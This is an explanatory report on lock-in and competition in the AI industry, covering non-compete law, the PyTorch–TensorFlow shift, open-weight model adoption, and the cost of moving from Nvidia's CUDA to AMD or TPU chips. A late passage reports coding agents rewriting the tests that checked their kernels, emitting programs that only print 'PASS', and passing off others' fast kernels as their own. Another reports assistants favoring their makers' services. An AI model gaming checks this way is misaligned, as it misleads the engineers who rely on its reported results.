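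In the United States, the press reported FTC inquiries into Microsoft's and Amazon's deals in 2024, and a Justice Department inquiry into Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025. Even if an authority treats such a deal as a merger, it may struggle to prove harm, because most of the start-ups are small and nobody can be sure what they would have become.

### The law on leaving

A non-compete clause is a contract term that bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce most such clauses since 1872. The main exception applies to owners who sell their business. Since 2024, state law has also barred employers from enforcing clauses signed outside California.

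Californian employers therefore depend on pay and unvested shares to keep people, though they can still sue over trade secrets. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential information before a planned move to OpenAI. Rules on non-compete clauses vary among other states. The FTC issued a nationwide ban on the clauses in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that August, and the agency dropped its appeal a year later.

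Britain allows more restrictions, which can affect researchers at DeepMind's main office in London. An employer can require several months' notice and put the employee on "garden leave", which means they stay at home on full pay and may not start another job. A non-compete clause can then apply if a court considers it no broader than necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. In May 2023, the British government proposed limiting these clauses to three months, but the limit had not become law by November 2025, when a later government asked for views on reform.

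Google DeepMind reportedly uses non-compete clauses of six to 12 months for some researchers and pays their normal salary during that time (Nolan). Labs release new models every few months, so after a year much of what someone knows about a particular model is out of date. Judgment about how to run large experiments stays useful for longer, so a rival may be willing to wait for a researcher who has it.

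China's Labor Contract Law allows non-compete clauses of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who know a company's secrets. The employer must pay monthly compensation while the clause applies. If the contract doesn't set an amount, an employee who obeys the clause can claim 30 percent of their average monthly pay over the previous year.

Chinese technology companies use noncompete clauses widely. In 2024, Chinese media reported that Alibaba had begun arbitration against a former technical leader of its Qwen team who had joined ByteDance. A researcher in China may have to wait twice as long to join a competitor as DeepMind's longest reported clause requires, and may receive less than a third of the pay during that time.

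## Shared software and the habits of developers

Researchers who change employers can often keep using the same software, because the main frameworks are free and rival companies share them. PyTorch began at Meta (then called Facebook), while TensorFlow and JAX come from Google. TensorFlow's early lead and Google's backing did not lock researchers in. By 2019, PyTorch was ahead of TensorFlow at every major research conference.

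### What a framework does

A framework stores a model's data and parameters as arrays, which are tables of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. It also calculates each parameter's gradient, which is the rate at which the model's error changes as the parameter increases. The gradient shows whether to raise or lower the parameter to reduce the error.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and predicts w × x. At the moment w is 3, and in the training data an x of 2 should give 10. The model predicts 6, so the squared error is 16, and

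gradient = 2x(wx − 10) = 2 × 2 × (6 − 10) = −16

The gradient is negative, so increasing w reduces the error. If each training step subtracts 0.01 times the gradient from w, one step raises w to 3.16 and reduces the squared error to about 13.5. Nobody could work out such formulas by hand for a model with billions of parameters. The framework records every operation, then works backward through the record, applying the rules of calculus to each operation.

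Chip makers often supply the kernels that a framework calls to run its operations, so two frameworks may run at about the same speed on the same chip.

In *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration*, Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write the same small model in TensorFlow and in JAX with its add-on library Flax to show what happens when code moves between frameworks. The model multiplies its inputs by an array of weights, rescales the results and shrinks any negative values.

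| Part of the model | TensorFlow | JAX with Flax |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying inputs by weights | One line of code | One line of code |
| Shrinking negative values | Multiplies by 0.3 by default | Multiplies by 0.01 by default |
| Averages used for rescaling | The framework updates them | The program must pass them in and collect the new values |
| Penalty on large weights | A setting on the layer | The program must calculate it |

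If the programmer forgets the second row, an input of −2 to that step becomes −0.6 in TensorFlow and −0.02 in JAX. The program still runs, so nothing alerts the programmer. The published JAX version contains a small discrepancy of this kind. It halves the penalty on the weights and also applies it to other parameters that the TensorFlow version does not penalize.

Moving a model from one software framework to another does not change its design, training data or trained parameters, although a programmer may have to rearrange the parameters. PyTorch, for example, usually puts an image's color channels before its height and width, whereas JAX puts them after, according to *Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning* (2026). A large commercial model is harder to move because the code that loads its data, trains it and measures its results also depends on the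 framework.

### How TensorFlow lost researchers

Several early frameworks came from universities, including Theano from a group in Montreal and Caffe from one at Berkeley. Torch, another early framework, had users at Facebook and DeepMind but required an unusual programming language, Lua. Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, and DeepMind switched to it the following year. In January 2017 Facebook released PyTorch, which brought Torch's approach to Python, the language most AI researchers already used. That September, the Montreal group announced that it would stop working on Theano. JAX came out in 2018.

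The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* counted the papers at leading conferences that mentioned PyTorch or TensorFlow but not both. It left out papers with authors from Google or Facebook.

| Conference | PyTorch, 2018 | PyTorch, 2019 | TensorFlow, 2018 | TensorFlow, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR (images) | 82 | 280 | 116 | 125 |
| NAACL (language) | 12 | 66 | 34 | 21 |
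| ACL (language) | 26 | 103 | 34 | 33 |
| ICLR (general) | 24 | 70 | 54 | 53 |
| ICML (general) | 23 | 69 | 40 | 53 |
| Total | 167 | 588 | 278 | 285 |

PyTorch's share of the total rose from 38 to 67 percent in one year. Horace He, who wrote the article, had just been an intern on the PyTorch team. But he published his code, and small choices in how he counted can't explain such a large change.

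The number of TensorFlow papers hardly changed. The count across the five conferences rose by 428 papers from the year before, and PyTorch accounted for 421 of them. Some researchers certainly switched, but TensorFlow could also have lost its lead without losing many users, because the field was growing so fast that newcomers could outnumber everyone already in it. In Arthur's model, a lead is decisive only if it outweighs the next person's own preference, and TensorFlow's lead evidently didn't. Researchers found PyTorch simpler and its errors easier to trace, since they could pause a program at any line and look at the numbers.

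Switching was also easy for researchers, who often start new code for each paper and test it on a few chips, so they had little to rewrite. Both frameworks used Python and called many of the same Nvidia kernels, so switching required little new learning and had little effect on speed. Staying with TensorFlow also took work, because Google kept replacing the commands for building a model and version 2.0 required users to change their code.

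TensorFlow 2.0 also copied PyTorch's way of running each operation immediately. The Gradient predicted that researchers would be slow to return to TensorFlow even if it became as good as PyTorch, because by then their collaborators used PyTorch and other people's code was easier to find in it. So the network effects that had failed to protect TensorFlow now favored PyTorch. The conference figures can't show how strong these effects were, since researchers may also have chosen PyTorch because it was still the better tool.

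TensorFlow lasted longer in commercial products than in research. It could run a model on a phone or on a server without Python, and update it without interrupting the service, at a time when PyTorch did these things badly. TensorFlow still had slightly more job advertisements than PyTorch in 2018 and 2019, 1,541 to 1,437. *Bringing machine learning to every developer's toolbox* (Moroney and Gordon, 2022) reported that 3 million software developers used TensorFlow, more than any other machine-learning tool. In a 2023 Stack Overflow survey, four years after TensorFlow had lost its lead at research conferences, 8.4 percent of developers used it and 7.9 percent used PyTorch, according to *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025).

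Even Google is locked in by its old code. Its developers now use JAX for most new work because it suits the company's TPU chips better, but Google still has thousands of models in TensorFlow. Nikolov and colleagues estimate that moving them to JAX by hand would take hundreds of years of expert engineers' time.

Anthropic, xAI and Apple also use Google's JAX as one of their tools for building large models, according to *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX* (Iyer and Kilaru, 2025). PyTorch's popularity among researchers therefore hasn't forced every frontier lab to adopt it. A lab with thousands of chips can afford to retrain a new employee if another framework uses those chips better.

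### Who pays for PyTorch

Companies pay for most of PyTorch through the salaries of the engineers who write it. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, studied 4,138 people who contributed code between April 2020 and September 2023. Meta employed 34 percent of them but made more than 70 percent of the commits, as programmers call sets of changes to the code. Another 964 people worked for 72 outside companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft, and made about 7 percent. (*Understanding the OSS Communities of Deep Learning Frameworks* puts Meta's share of PyTorch developers at 64 percent, perhaps because it counts fewer occasional contributors.)

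In September 2022 Meta handed control of PyTorch to the new PyTorch Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. The founding board had representatives from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022). The PyTorch Foundation wants to earn more from training courses and certificates.

PyTorch was free both before and after the change. Only the right to decide its future moved, so Yue and Nagle could measure how much that right mattered to other companies. They compared contributors from outside companies with other contributors before and after the announcement, and found that participation by the outside companies rose by about 25 percent. The whole increase came from chip makers. Companies that only used PyTorch, such as cloud providers and application developers, contributed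 no more than before.

Yue and Nagle favor the explanation that chip makers had feared what economists call hold-up. A chip maker has to write a lot of code to make PyTorch run well on its chips, and that code is useless for anything else. While Meta was in charge, it could have waited for a chip maker to finish the work and then changed PyTorch to the chip maker's disadvantage. App developers have less to lose from such a change.

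Meta's own contributions rose at first and then fell sharply, so the total number of contributors grew only slightly. Both changes are harder to interpret because Meta cut about 21,000 jobs in the months after the transfer, and ChatGPT, released that November, gave chip makers a new reason to support AI software. Yue and Nagle repeated the comparison with TensorFlow's contributors as a control group and got the same result for chip makers. This accounts for a general rise in demand for AI software, but not for one that favored PyTorch. Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, which had no role in the study.

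### What a company gains by giving a framework away

A company that gives away its framework may hope for recruits who already know it. The Gradient reported in 2019 that many of the researchers Google wanted to hire preferred PyTorch, but it offered no measurements. Good evidence on how much a framework helps with hiring is lacking. Meta also has to share any advantage with other companies that use PyTorch. OpenAI adopted it as its standard in 2020, so graduates who knew PyTorch were as useful there as at Meta.

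There is better evidence that outsiders improve the software. Only 7 percent of the commits are theirs, but these include work that lets PyTorch run on more kinds of chip. That could give Meta, a very large buyer of chips, a wider choice of suppliers.

Influence over standards is harder to measure. The chip makers' reaction suggests they took Meta's control seriously, and Meta's engineers probably kept some informal influence after 2022 because they had written most of the code. A free framework can also stop a competitor from setting the standard. Google promoted TensorFlow partly to help its cloud business, and The Gradient pointed out that this gave Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia a reason to support PyTorch. All three later joined PyTorch's board.

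### From Llama to Qwen

Communities also form around open-weight models. Developers download a model, train it a little further on their own data and often publish the result, called a derivative. They also share instructions and compressed versions that run on cheaper computers. A model therefore becomes more useful as more people use it, much as a framework does.

Even so, the leading model family has changed twice in about two years. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. The French company Mistral accounted for 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's Llama peaked at 44 percent in August 2024. Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, by which time Llama had fallen to 11 percent.

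Download totals changed more slowly because Lambert and Brand counted them cumulatively. Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million. Chinese models together had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models.

Download counts are an imprecise measure of how many people use a model. An automatic test may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company that copies a model to its own servers may be counted only once. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads, and Qwen offers many of them. However, Lambert and Brand found the same general trend in other data. According to them, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which used Hugging Face's more precise internal records, also reached many of the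 same conclusions.

Scientific papers provide an independent check. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) used software to find 157,446 papers in which researchers had used a language model rather than just mentioned one. Among papers that relied on a single model family, Qwen's share reached 22.0 percent in the first half of 2026, while Llama's fell to 8.6 percent from 12.0 percent in 2025. OpenAI's GPT models, nearly all of them closed, still led with 44.2 percent, down from 80.9 percent in 2023.

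Much of Qwen's rise among scientists was in China. After adjusting for differences such as the field of research, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 percent of single-family papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2 percent of those with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0 percent with a Chinese institution and 18.5 percent with no visible link. Chinese researchers may choose Qwen because it handles Chinese well, because it is easier to access in China than American services, or because their colleagues use it. The data can't separate these reasons, but they suggest that scientists in different countries are settling on different models.

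Developers can change models quickly because most open-weight models run in the same software. Someone who uses PyTorch and Hugging Face's library can often try Qwen instead of Llama by changing the model's name in their program. They still have to repeat any extra training and check that their old prompts still work, but this usually takes far less effort than rewriting the program.

Developers who use a model through an online service don't even have to download it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Llama handled 37.4 percent of the text processed by the top ten open-weight models in January 2025. By August it had dropped out of the monthly top ten. Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2 percent of the top ten's text the following month. Older models last longer among developers who have built on them. Meta released few new models in the year to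 early 2026, yet about a tenth of new derivative models were still based on Llama.

### Coding assistants and the choice of tools

Many programmers now let an AI model write their code, and the model may choose the libraries too. It learned from existing code, in which older tools are common, so it could help an established tool keep its lead.

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models, most of them released in 2024. They asked each model 100 times to write the first code for a deep learning project without naming a framework. Six models used TensorFlow in at least 75 percent of their answers, and a seventh always used Keras, a library closely tied to it. The eighth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, always chose PyTorch. Most of the models thus used the framework that researchers had turned away from five years earlier.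 This may have reasonably reflected the habits of programmers in general, who were still evenly divided in 2023.

The models also rarely used newer tools for other jobs. They used pandas, a library for handling tables of data, in 58 percent of a set of programming tasks, but never used Polars, a newer library that was gaining popularity twice as fast by one measure.

An assistant can also favor an established tool by making fewer mistakes with it. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, gave five models 3,011 programming problems in nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 80 percent on the first attempt in Python but only 24 percent in Erlang and 21 percent in Racket, two languages with far less public code. In a separate test of 17 web applications, assistants usually succeeded within three attempts with popular web frameworks, but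 with the least common ones they often needed more than five attempts or failed. Gu and colleagues didn't test PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX.

Better models may reduce this disadvantage for tools that are only moderately popular. Qwen3-Turbo, the weakest model at Python in the experiment, solved 37 percent of the problems in Python and 2 percent in Rust. DeepSeek-V3 solved 80 percent in Python and 71 percent in Rust. JAX has a large body of public code and is probably closer to Rust than to Racket in this respect.

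Assistants may also favor their own makers. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, asked models to write programs that needed an outside service, such as translation or data storage, for which several companies had suitable products. They compared models whose makers had ties to one of these companies with three models that had no such ties:

bias = share of programs using the affiliated company's services − average share among the three unaffiliated models

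Six of the ten affiliated models showed a clear bias, of up to 18.8 percentage points. When models worked as agents and wrote a ten-file project, the bias reached 39.2 points. In the strongest case, once a model had used its affiliated company's services in the first file, it used them again in about 90 percent of the later files where any company's services would have worked. An assistant's early choice could therefore leave a developer dependent on one company.

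Coding assistants have less choice of libraries when they work on existing projects. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed to real projects. Only 1.3 percent added a new library. The agents used a wide range of libraries, probably because the projects already did. Assistants are therefore likely to have most influence at the start of a project, when changing tools would still be easy.

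But AI can also make it easier to leave an established tool. Google built a system of agents to move its TensorFlow models to JAX. One agent plans the work, another divides it up and a third writes and tests the code. Nikolov and colleagues timed the system on two models that engineers had already moved by hand, the first in about 16 hours and the second in about 32. With the agents, an engineer spent about 2 hours reviewing and correcting the first model and about 5 on the second, so the work was 8 and 6.4 times as fast. For small models, experts estimated a speedup of only 1.7 times.

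The agents' code was incomplete. On six other YouTube models, it contained 59 to 95 percent of the features on a checklist, with the lowest scores for the largest models. These tests used Gemini 3 Pro, and newer language models would probably do better. Other researchers have built translators from PyTorch to JAX. *Learning Bug Context for PyTorch-to-JAX Translation with LLMs* (2025), for instance, improves translation by giving the language model examples of typical errors and their corrections.

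Rewriting the code may be the smaller part of the work. At 32 hours a model, 200 years of full-time work would move more than 11,000 models. Google speaks of thousands of models and hundreds of years, so either most models take much longer than the two it timed, or much of the effort goes into testing them and putting them into service. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) reports that such a move traditionally took several months of an engineer's time and now takes a few weeks. Even with AI's help, a company with thousands of old models would need a good reason to move them all.

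## Nvidia's CUDA and the cost of changing chips

Researchers could move quickly from TensorFlow to PyTorch, partly because both frameworks called the same Nvidia kernels. A developer who switches from Nvidia to another company's chips has to replace those kernels and much of the software around them. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 so that programmers could use its graphics chips, or GPUs, for general calculations. The name now covers several layers of software, and most of them work only on Nvidia's chips.

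### The layers of CUDA

CUDA's lowest layer is a programming language, an extension of C++ in which engineers write kernels. Nvidia's compiler turns a kernel into instructions for a particular Nvidia chip. Rivals' chips can't run these instructions, as AMD (2026) explains in a guide for CUDA programmers, so the programmer has to translate the original code and compile it again.

Few AI developers write every kernel themselves. Nvidia supplies tuned kernels in libraries such as cuBLAS, for matrix arithmetic, and cuDNN, for common neural-network operations. Its NCCL library moves data between chips. Nvidia has fitted NCCL closely to its own NVLink connections and InfiniBand networks, which makes leaving more expensive, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic Claude仅用3天完成AI模型适配AMD GPU，英伟达CUDA护城河遇挑战* (2026). Debugging tools help engineers find why a kernel is slow or gives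 wrong answers. PyTorch and the other frameworks contain a great deal of code for calling Nvidia's libraries.

Nvidia also gives universities free GPUs and training materials, so many students know CUDA before they have an employer.

A programmer can multiply two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices in PyTorch by writing x @ w. Nothing in that line is specific to Nvidia. If the matrices are in an Nvidia GPU's memory, PyTorch calls the cuBLAS library, which contains many kernels for matrix multiplication and picks one to suit the size of the matrices, the number format and the chip model. The kernel then runs on the chip's tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once.

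The choice of kernel matters because a GPU can calculate much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. The multiplication takes

2 × 8,192³ ≈ 1.1 trillion operations

An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion of these per second in a 16-bit format, so the job could take as little as 1.1 thousandths of a second. A naive kernel, however, might fetch two numbers from main memory for every multiplication, or 2.2 trillion bytes in total. The H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the job would take two-thirds of a second, about 600 times as long. A good kernel copies blocks of both matrices into a small, fast memory inside the processor and uses each number many times. The best block size depends on the chip, so a kernel tuned for one chip may run poorly on another.

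If the matrices are too large for one GPU, several GPUs each calculate part of the result and NCCL combines the parts. The programmer's line of PyTorch would work on another company's chip, but almost all the software beneath it would have to change. For a common operation like this one, the rival chip maker has already written the replacement software. A lab that has written its own kernels must port them itself.

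### The alternatives

AMD has copied CUDA's structure. Its software, ROCm, has a counterpart for most of Nvidia's libraries, and its language, HIP, is so close to CUDA that a tool called HIPIFY can translate much of the code by changing names. One version of the tool searches for patterns in the text, and a more reliable version analyzes the structure of the program. PyTorch's AMD edition keeps the word "cuda" in its commands, so many ordinary PyTorch programs run without changes.

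In a test by AMD, HIPIFY preserved up to 81 percent of a 659-line radar-style program, leaving at least 125 lines to change. The test covered only this one very small program and didn't measure how fast the translated code ran.

Google's TPUs instead rely on a compiler called XLA, which receives a large part of the model's computation at once, merges operations where it can, and arranges them for the TPU's large grids of multipliers. Most developers who use JAX therefore never write a kernel. Those who already have CUDA kernels can't convert them by changing names, because a TPU works too differently. Amazon's Trainium chips also rely on a compiler, part of a software package called Neuron. Amazon documents once described CUDA as a major obstacle to the adoption of its chips, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*. Epoch AI estimates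 that Nvidia supplied most of the AI compute that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had acquired by the end of 2025.

Engineers can also write kernels in a language that isn't tied to one chip maker. The best known is Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021. The programmer describes what to do with one block of data, and the compiler works out the details for an Nvidia or AMD chip. PyTorch can generate Triton code automatically. Triton greatly reduces the rewriting needed to change chips, but it reduces the tuning less, since the block size that suits one chip may be wrong for the other.

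### How well they perform

Mince, Dinh and colleagues measured how much of a framework still works when developers move it to a different kind of chip in *The Grand Illusion* (2023). They picked more than 60 functions, including the most popular, from each of three frameworks and ran the frameworks' own tests on an Nvidia T4 and a Google TPU. The table shows the share of functions that passed every test.

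| Framework | Nvidia GPU | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 92% | 57% |
| TensorFlow | 78% | 71% |
| JAX | 98% | 97% |

Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81 percent were more than ten times slower on the TPU. The time to sort a list of numbers rose from 0.16 milliseconds to almost a second. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones. By contrast, moving from the T4 to the A100, a newer and much more powerful Nvidia chip, left PyTorch's pass rate at 92 percent. JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, moved easily in both directions, and 92 percent of its functions were faster on the TPU.

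These results probably exaggerate the penalty for a complete model. XLA works best when it can optimize many operations together, and the tests ran functions one at a time. The tests also used software from 2022 and 2023. Still, a research group with a lot of PyTorch code would have found a TPU hard to use at the time, however good the chip was.

More recent evidence on AMD comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs a public test of how fast different chips answer requests with open-weight models. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that AMD's MI355X had caught up with Nvidia's B200 on one recent model, MiniMax M3. On another, Kimi K2.5, better software made the same AMD chips respond up to 18 times as fast within 30 days. Comparisons of chips therefore depend partly on software and can be out of date within a month.

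AMD does worse when a model runs across many machines. Many leading models contain hundreds of sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 in each layer that uses them. On a machine with eight GPUs, each GPU has to hold 32 of a layer's experts. Spreading them over 64 GPUs leaves four on each and frees memory to serve more users. Nvidia reports that spreading out the experts of a later DeepSeek model raised output per chip by up to 2.28 times. Since early 2024, public software for Nvidia's chips has combined this method with another, in which some machines process the prompts and others generate the answers. AMD published its first instructions for the combination in January 2026.

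Shan and colleagues also found errors that a speed test would miss. In one AMD setup, DeepSeek-R1 solved about 94 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, but only about 80 percent when the system handled 64 requests at a time. An earlier fault had made the model write fluent answers that were all wrong. AMD fixed the earlier fault in June 2026 but declined to prioritize the drop in accuracy.

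### When switching pays

A cheaper chip can therefore be worth buying even if it is somewhat slower, provided the saving covers the cost of moving. Consider a buyer who would spend $100 million on Nvidia chips. A rival's chips cost 20 percent less but deliver 90 percent of the performance, so the same amount of work costs

$100 million × 0.80 / 0.90 = $88.9 million

The buyer would save $11.1 million on chips. If porting the software costs $15 million, staying with Nvidia is $3.9 million cheaper. But a buyer who would spend $1 billion saves $111 million and pays the same $15 million, so leaving is $96 million cheaper. The two choices cost the same when the buyer's Nvidia spending is

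porting cost / (1 − relative price / relative performance) = $15 million / (1 − 0.80 / 0.90) = $135 million

Lock-in therefore affects small buyers more than large ones, as long as the cost of porting doesn't rise in proportion to the number of chips. If the port reaches only 85 percent of Nvidia's performance, the buyer has to spend $255 million before switching saves money. At 80 percent, switching saves no money, however much the buyer spends.

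The largest buyers also pay less. AMD has promised its own shares to OpenAI and Meta if they buy enough of its chips. Shan and colleagues calculate that these shares could be worth close to 105 percent of the chips' price, but only if AMD's stock reaches $600. Big customers can also afford to maintain software for several kinds of chip. Anthropic's compute contracts, for example, cover both TPUs and GPUs (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

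Even they have to repeat some of the porting work for new generations of chips. AMD's new MI455X uses a different set of instructions from the MI355X, so engineers have to write and test kernels for both. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is much closer to its predecessor. Large buyers can also end up with a bad product. Microsoft dropped AMD after the MI300X, which had unreliable memory and poor software, and skipped the next two models, but it has now agreed to deploy the MI455X.

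Some small buyers have almost no code to port. A company that runs a standard open-weight model through popular serving software may never work with CUDA directly, because other people have already adapted that software to AMD's chips. Andrew Dieckman, who runs AMD's data-center GPU business, said in July 2026 that customers hardly mention CUDA to him anymore, according to 快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (2026). Dieckman has a commercial interest in saying so, and customers who depend on CUDA are less likely to be talking to AMD.

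The image-generation company Midjourney cut its monthly computing bill from $2.1 million to $0.7 million by moving to TPUs, according to *英伟达，必有一劫* (董, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. At that rate, even a $15 million port would pay for itself in 11 months. Savings that large would make switching worthwhile for many small companies, but this is a single case, and changes to Midjourney's own models may have contributed. The buyers with the most reason to stay with Nvidia are probably medium-sized companies that have written many kernels of their own but don't buy enough chips to spread the cost of porting them.

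### The hardware lottery

University researchers with a new idea face a similar problem because an unusual model often needs kernels that nobody has written yet. Hooker (2020), a computer scientist then at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had the basic training method by the 1980s, but the ordinary processors of the time were badly suited to it. The idea looked like a failure until researchers began to use GPUs, chips developed for video games. In 2012, Google trained networks on tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores, while a group in Toronto used two GPUs to train AlexNet, which won a leading image-recognition contest.

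Hooker feared that specialized AI chips would make unusual ideas even harder to pursue. One such idea was the capsule network, a design that Geoffrey Hinton helped develop to make image recognition less dependent on the angle of view. Its operations didn't fit neatly into large matrix multiplications, so it ran slowly on the chips and software of the time. Hooker proposed better software tools to make it easier to try an idea on different hardware. She later co-wrote the study of portability with Mince.

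A common objection is that deep learning succeeded on its merits. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that methods which keep improving with more compute eventually beat methods that rely on human cleverness. Two Google DeepMind employees make this argument in a post on Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers, and add that a single standard type of hardware lets everyone benefit from the same improvements. But they worry that nobody uses other kinds of hardware because the software is missing, and nobody writes the software because there are no users.

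Sutton's argument doesn't settle the matter, because the price of more compute depends on which calculations the chips do well. A method that would improve with a thousand times as many calculations won't get that many if each one is slow.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes a different objection, that researchers also influence hardware design. Nvidia, for example, first added tensor cores to its GPUs in 2017, after neural networks had become an important use of them. So the chips and the models have adapted to each other, and the outcome involved less luck than the word "lottery" suggests. But this doesn't help a newcomer whose idea needs a different kind of chip.

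Transformers run very well on GPUs because most of their computation is large matrix multiplication. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) reasonably argues that this proves only that hardware affected which designs were cheap and convenient enough to dominate research, not that other designs were better. Mince and colleagues showed that leaving the usual combinations of software and chips put researchers at a disadvantage, but nobody can measure the value of the ideas they dropped as a result. Historians have the same difficulty with Arthur's example of steam cars, because they can't measure how good the cars would have become with further development.

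### Ports written by AI

In 2026, several people claimed that AI coding agents had made CUDA's advantage obsolete. In one widely shared case, a Reddit user said that Anthropic's Claude Code had taken 30 minutes to port an entire CUDA backend, the part of a program that runs on the GPU, to ROCm, which AMD modeled on CUDA. The only problem, the user said, was that the two versions arranged their data differently. But Zuhair points out in *The "Famous" Claude Code Has Managed to Port NVIDIA's CUDA Backend* that the user didn't say what the program was. The HIPIFY tool could already do much of the routine translation. Zuhair expects agents to have more trouble with large, interconnected programs and with kernels that depend on the details of a chip's memory.

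Jeremy Nixon, the founder of the start-up Infinity, said that agents had taken about ten hours to build software similar to CUDA for the chip company d-Matrix. He offered this as proof that others could now match one of Nvidia's biggest advantages, but the new software isn't necessarily as fast or reliable as CUDA, which engineers have improved for almost 20 years.

Anthropic has the strongest case so far, because it runs models for paying customers. In November 2026 it told investors that its model Claude Mythos Preview had adapted another model to AMD's MI355X in about three days, a job that usually takes six to 12 months. The result covers only prompt processing for one model, according to *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026). A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, which suits large matrix multiplications, but it has to write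 the answer one token at a time, which depends much more on memory speed and needs different kernels. Getting prompt processing to work at a usable speed is therefore progress, but not a complete port.

Anthropic was selling shares and its own coding models at the time, so it had reasons to choose an impressive example. *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Timing Blurs After AMD's $5bn Bet* (Holloway, 2026) reports that AMD had also committed up to $5 billion to the company. But Anthropic has agreed to deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, more power than all its computing reportedly used at the end of 2025, and it would be unlikely to do so if it expected the software to fail.

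SemiAnalysis has used agents for similar work. Shan and colleagues describe a team of two or three engineers whose agents set up tests of new models, find faults in the public software and suggest fixes. They say such a small team couldn't have worked this fast three to six months earlier. AMD's own agent, GEAK, made a whole system about 22 percent faster by rewriting one group of kernels, but its gains on another type of kernel stopped at around 10 percent.

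The hard part is checking whether a new kernel is any good. AMD had to stop agents from rewriting the tests that checked their work. It also built a detector for programs that only print "PASS", and banned certain ready-made libraries so that agents couldn't pass off someone else's fast kernel as their own. Bing Xu, who sold an earlier chip-software company to Nvidia, told Business Insider that verification is now the biggest bottleneck. Chris Lattner, whose company Modular makes software for many kinds of chip, called the excitement "very overblown", because writing the code is a small part of the job compared with tuning it for real use.

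Verification also takes chips, because each agent needs GPUs to run its code and one engineer may direct dozens of agents. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's internal software teams have less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia's have. In July 2026, AMD managers took machines away from a team that was close to a testing goal, and its progress reversed. Coding agents have therefore made AMD less dependent on scarce CUDA experts but more dependent on spare chips. In 2024, SemiAnalysis gave AMD no chance of catching up, but it now gives AMD a great chance if the company can provide its engineers with enough chips and solve the manufacturing problems with its new servers.

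Nvidia replies that developers use its libraries more every year and that it also uses agents to write and test CUDA faster. It expects the move from training to inference to increase demand for chips and software that one company has designed together, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026). Agents may well help Nvidia as much as AMD, but buyers would still have more choice, because a rival's software doesn't have to equal Nvidia's if its chips are cheap enough. In the earlier example, cutting the cost of the port from $15 million to $1.5 million would make switching worthwhile for anyone who spends more than $13.5 million on chips, but only if the agents' kernels still reach 90 percent of Nvidia's performance.

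## China's companies, graduates and chips

AMD has to win over customers who could stay with Nvidia, but many of Huawei's customers can't buy Nvidia's best chips, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The two countries' AI industries therefore run partly on different hardware and software. They are still closely connected in other ways, since many researchers in American labs grew up in China and some American start-ups build their products on Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen.

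China became the second center of AI development largely because it already had big internet companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance own data centers, employ thousands of engineers and earn enough from shopping, games and advertising to pay for AI research. They also face little foreign competition at home, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China. Chinese universities, meanwhile, produce a great deal of AI research. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 46 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 and China with 41, compared with 64 and 33 in 2021. (A paper with authors in both countries counts for both.)

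### From university to company

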